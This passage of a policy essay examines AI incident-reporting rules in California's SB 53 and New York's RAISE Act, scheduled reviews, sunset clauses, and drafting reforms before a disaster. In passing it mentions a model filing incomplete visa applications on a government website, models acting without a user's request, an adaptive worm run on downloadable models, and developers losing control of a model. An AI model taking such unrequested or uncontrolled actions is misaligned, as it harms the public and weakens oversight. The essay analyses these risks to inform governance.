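| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Yes, if the event is of a listed kind and is evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, amended text | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

Every category of reportable incident in SB 53 except deception requires harm. If someone steals a frontier model, for example, the developer has to report it only if the theft leads to death or injury. The deception category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the law, since nobody was hurt and the models were in a test.

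New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that legislators could have foreseen such a case. Its list of reportable events included the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and a model acting on its own without a user's request, so the attack would probably have qualified. The act would also have been in force by then under its original terms, which set it to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it in December 2025. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its definition of a reportable event with California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack.

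This weakens the first argument for waiting. SB 53 did not cover the attack, but ignorance of the hazard is a poor explanation for that gap, because another state had already written a broader rule.

Broader definitions also have problems. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. A criterion for near misses correctly picked out a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database before anyone did much damage. But the criteria excluded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, which the study labels a near miss. Gomez and colleagues also recommend a short list of events that count whatever the harm. The World Health Organization has such a list, and its members must report even a single case of smallpox. The AI version would include the theft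 of a model and a developer's loss of control over one.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a safety case before releasing a model and counting any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report the incident, and a government agency could investigate and require every relevant company to fix the same weakness. This definition could catch failures that nobody had thought to list, but a developer could write claims so vague that no event would weaken them. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

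The federal government has started to build a system for reporting and handling AI incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes what followed Anthropic's report that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

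Any system that relies on the largest developers will have gaps. Other companies' incidents came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They are more worried by a June 2026 finding from the University of Toronto, where researchers showed that models anyone can download and run could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would be watching such a worm, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that is independent of the companies. Reports from the public would also help, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents in a study of AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

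### Scheduled reviews

A review date puts a rule back on the agenda whether or not anything has gone wrong. The yearly review in California's SB 53 covers only three definitions, which determine which models and companies the law covers. The state's technology department does not have to consider whether the definition of an incident is too narrow, or whether companies should go on setting their own thresholds. New York's review, which starts in 2028, is broader, and the responsible office can recommend changes to any part of the act. The legislature in either state can ignore the recommendations.

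Agencies often skip reviews that nobody can force them to do, as the Federal Reserve did with the review of its surcharge on the largest banks. American air pollution law is better designed. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and it lets citizens sue if the agency doesn't. The agency left its limit on lead in the air unchanged for 30 years, although research had shown harm to children at lower and lower doses. Residents near a Missouri lead smelter and an environmental group sued, a court set a deadline, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level.

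No sudden disaster forced that change, although children had been breathing the lead for decades. It also made the rule stricter despite opposition from an organised industry, which is the hardest kind of change to achieve in a quiet period. Neither state's AI law gives outsiders a comparable right to enforce the review. Adding one would cost little, though a lawsuit that forces an agency to decide doesn't ensure a good decision.

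### Expiry dates

An expiry clause, which SB 53 lacks, is stronger because the law lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. Romano would put one in every law that follows a crisis.

Sunset clauses can fail in opposite ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 so that it could reconsider them calmly. The deadline forced a debate, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the powers permanent.

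A useful law can also disappear by accident. From 2007, a federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it before it expired in July 2023, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their authority, and Congress had still not restored it two years later.

The second failure is more worrying for AI safety law, because a company that wanted no rule at all would only have to delay the vote. It would be safer to put the expiry date on a detail likely to go out of date, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and to name a replacement that takes effect if the legislature does nothing. The replacement could be a figure that an agency sets. Companies would then have a reason to take part in the revision, since blocking it wouldn't free them from the duty.

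### Drafting the reform before the disaster

Quick reforms after past disasters usually used a text that somebody had already written, so people who want better AI rules have good reason to draft them now. But politicians may use a finished plan even if it doesn't fit the disaster. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. The supplement cites this as a sign that even a minor AI catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence. The example is better as a warning, because a reform that ignores the cause of an accident leaves it in place.

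A draft law written before an accident should therefore state which failures it would prevent, so that legislators can compare those failures with what investigators find. Such a draft can go out of date as quickly as SB 53's computing threshold, but without one, legislators may have only the industry's draft to work from after an accident.

Someone who prepares for a disaster in this way still tries to correct a weak law today, and keeps a draft ready in case that fails. Relying on a disaster would mean accepting the weak law in the expectation that an accident will correct it. For SB 53, preparing would mean asking the legislature to widen the definition of an incident now, while also drafting a bill that lets the state investigate serious incidents itself.

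Some campaigners think that getting politicians to act before a disaster will be easier for AI than the history of other industries suggests. They argue that politicians could wait for a train crash or an oil spill because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. This would strongly motivate politicians who already believe in the danger, but most of the campaigners' work is convincing the others.

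In the model, a ready draft raises *p*, the chance that a recoverable crisis leads to adequate reform. Doubling *p* from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 31% to 18%, which is well worth the effort. But no draft can bring the risk below *q*, the chance that the first crisis is unrecoverable. Only precautions in force before that crisis can lower *q*.
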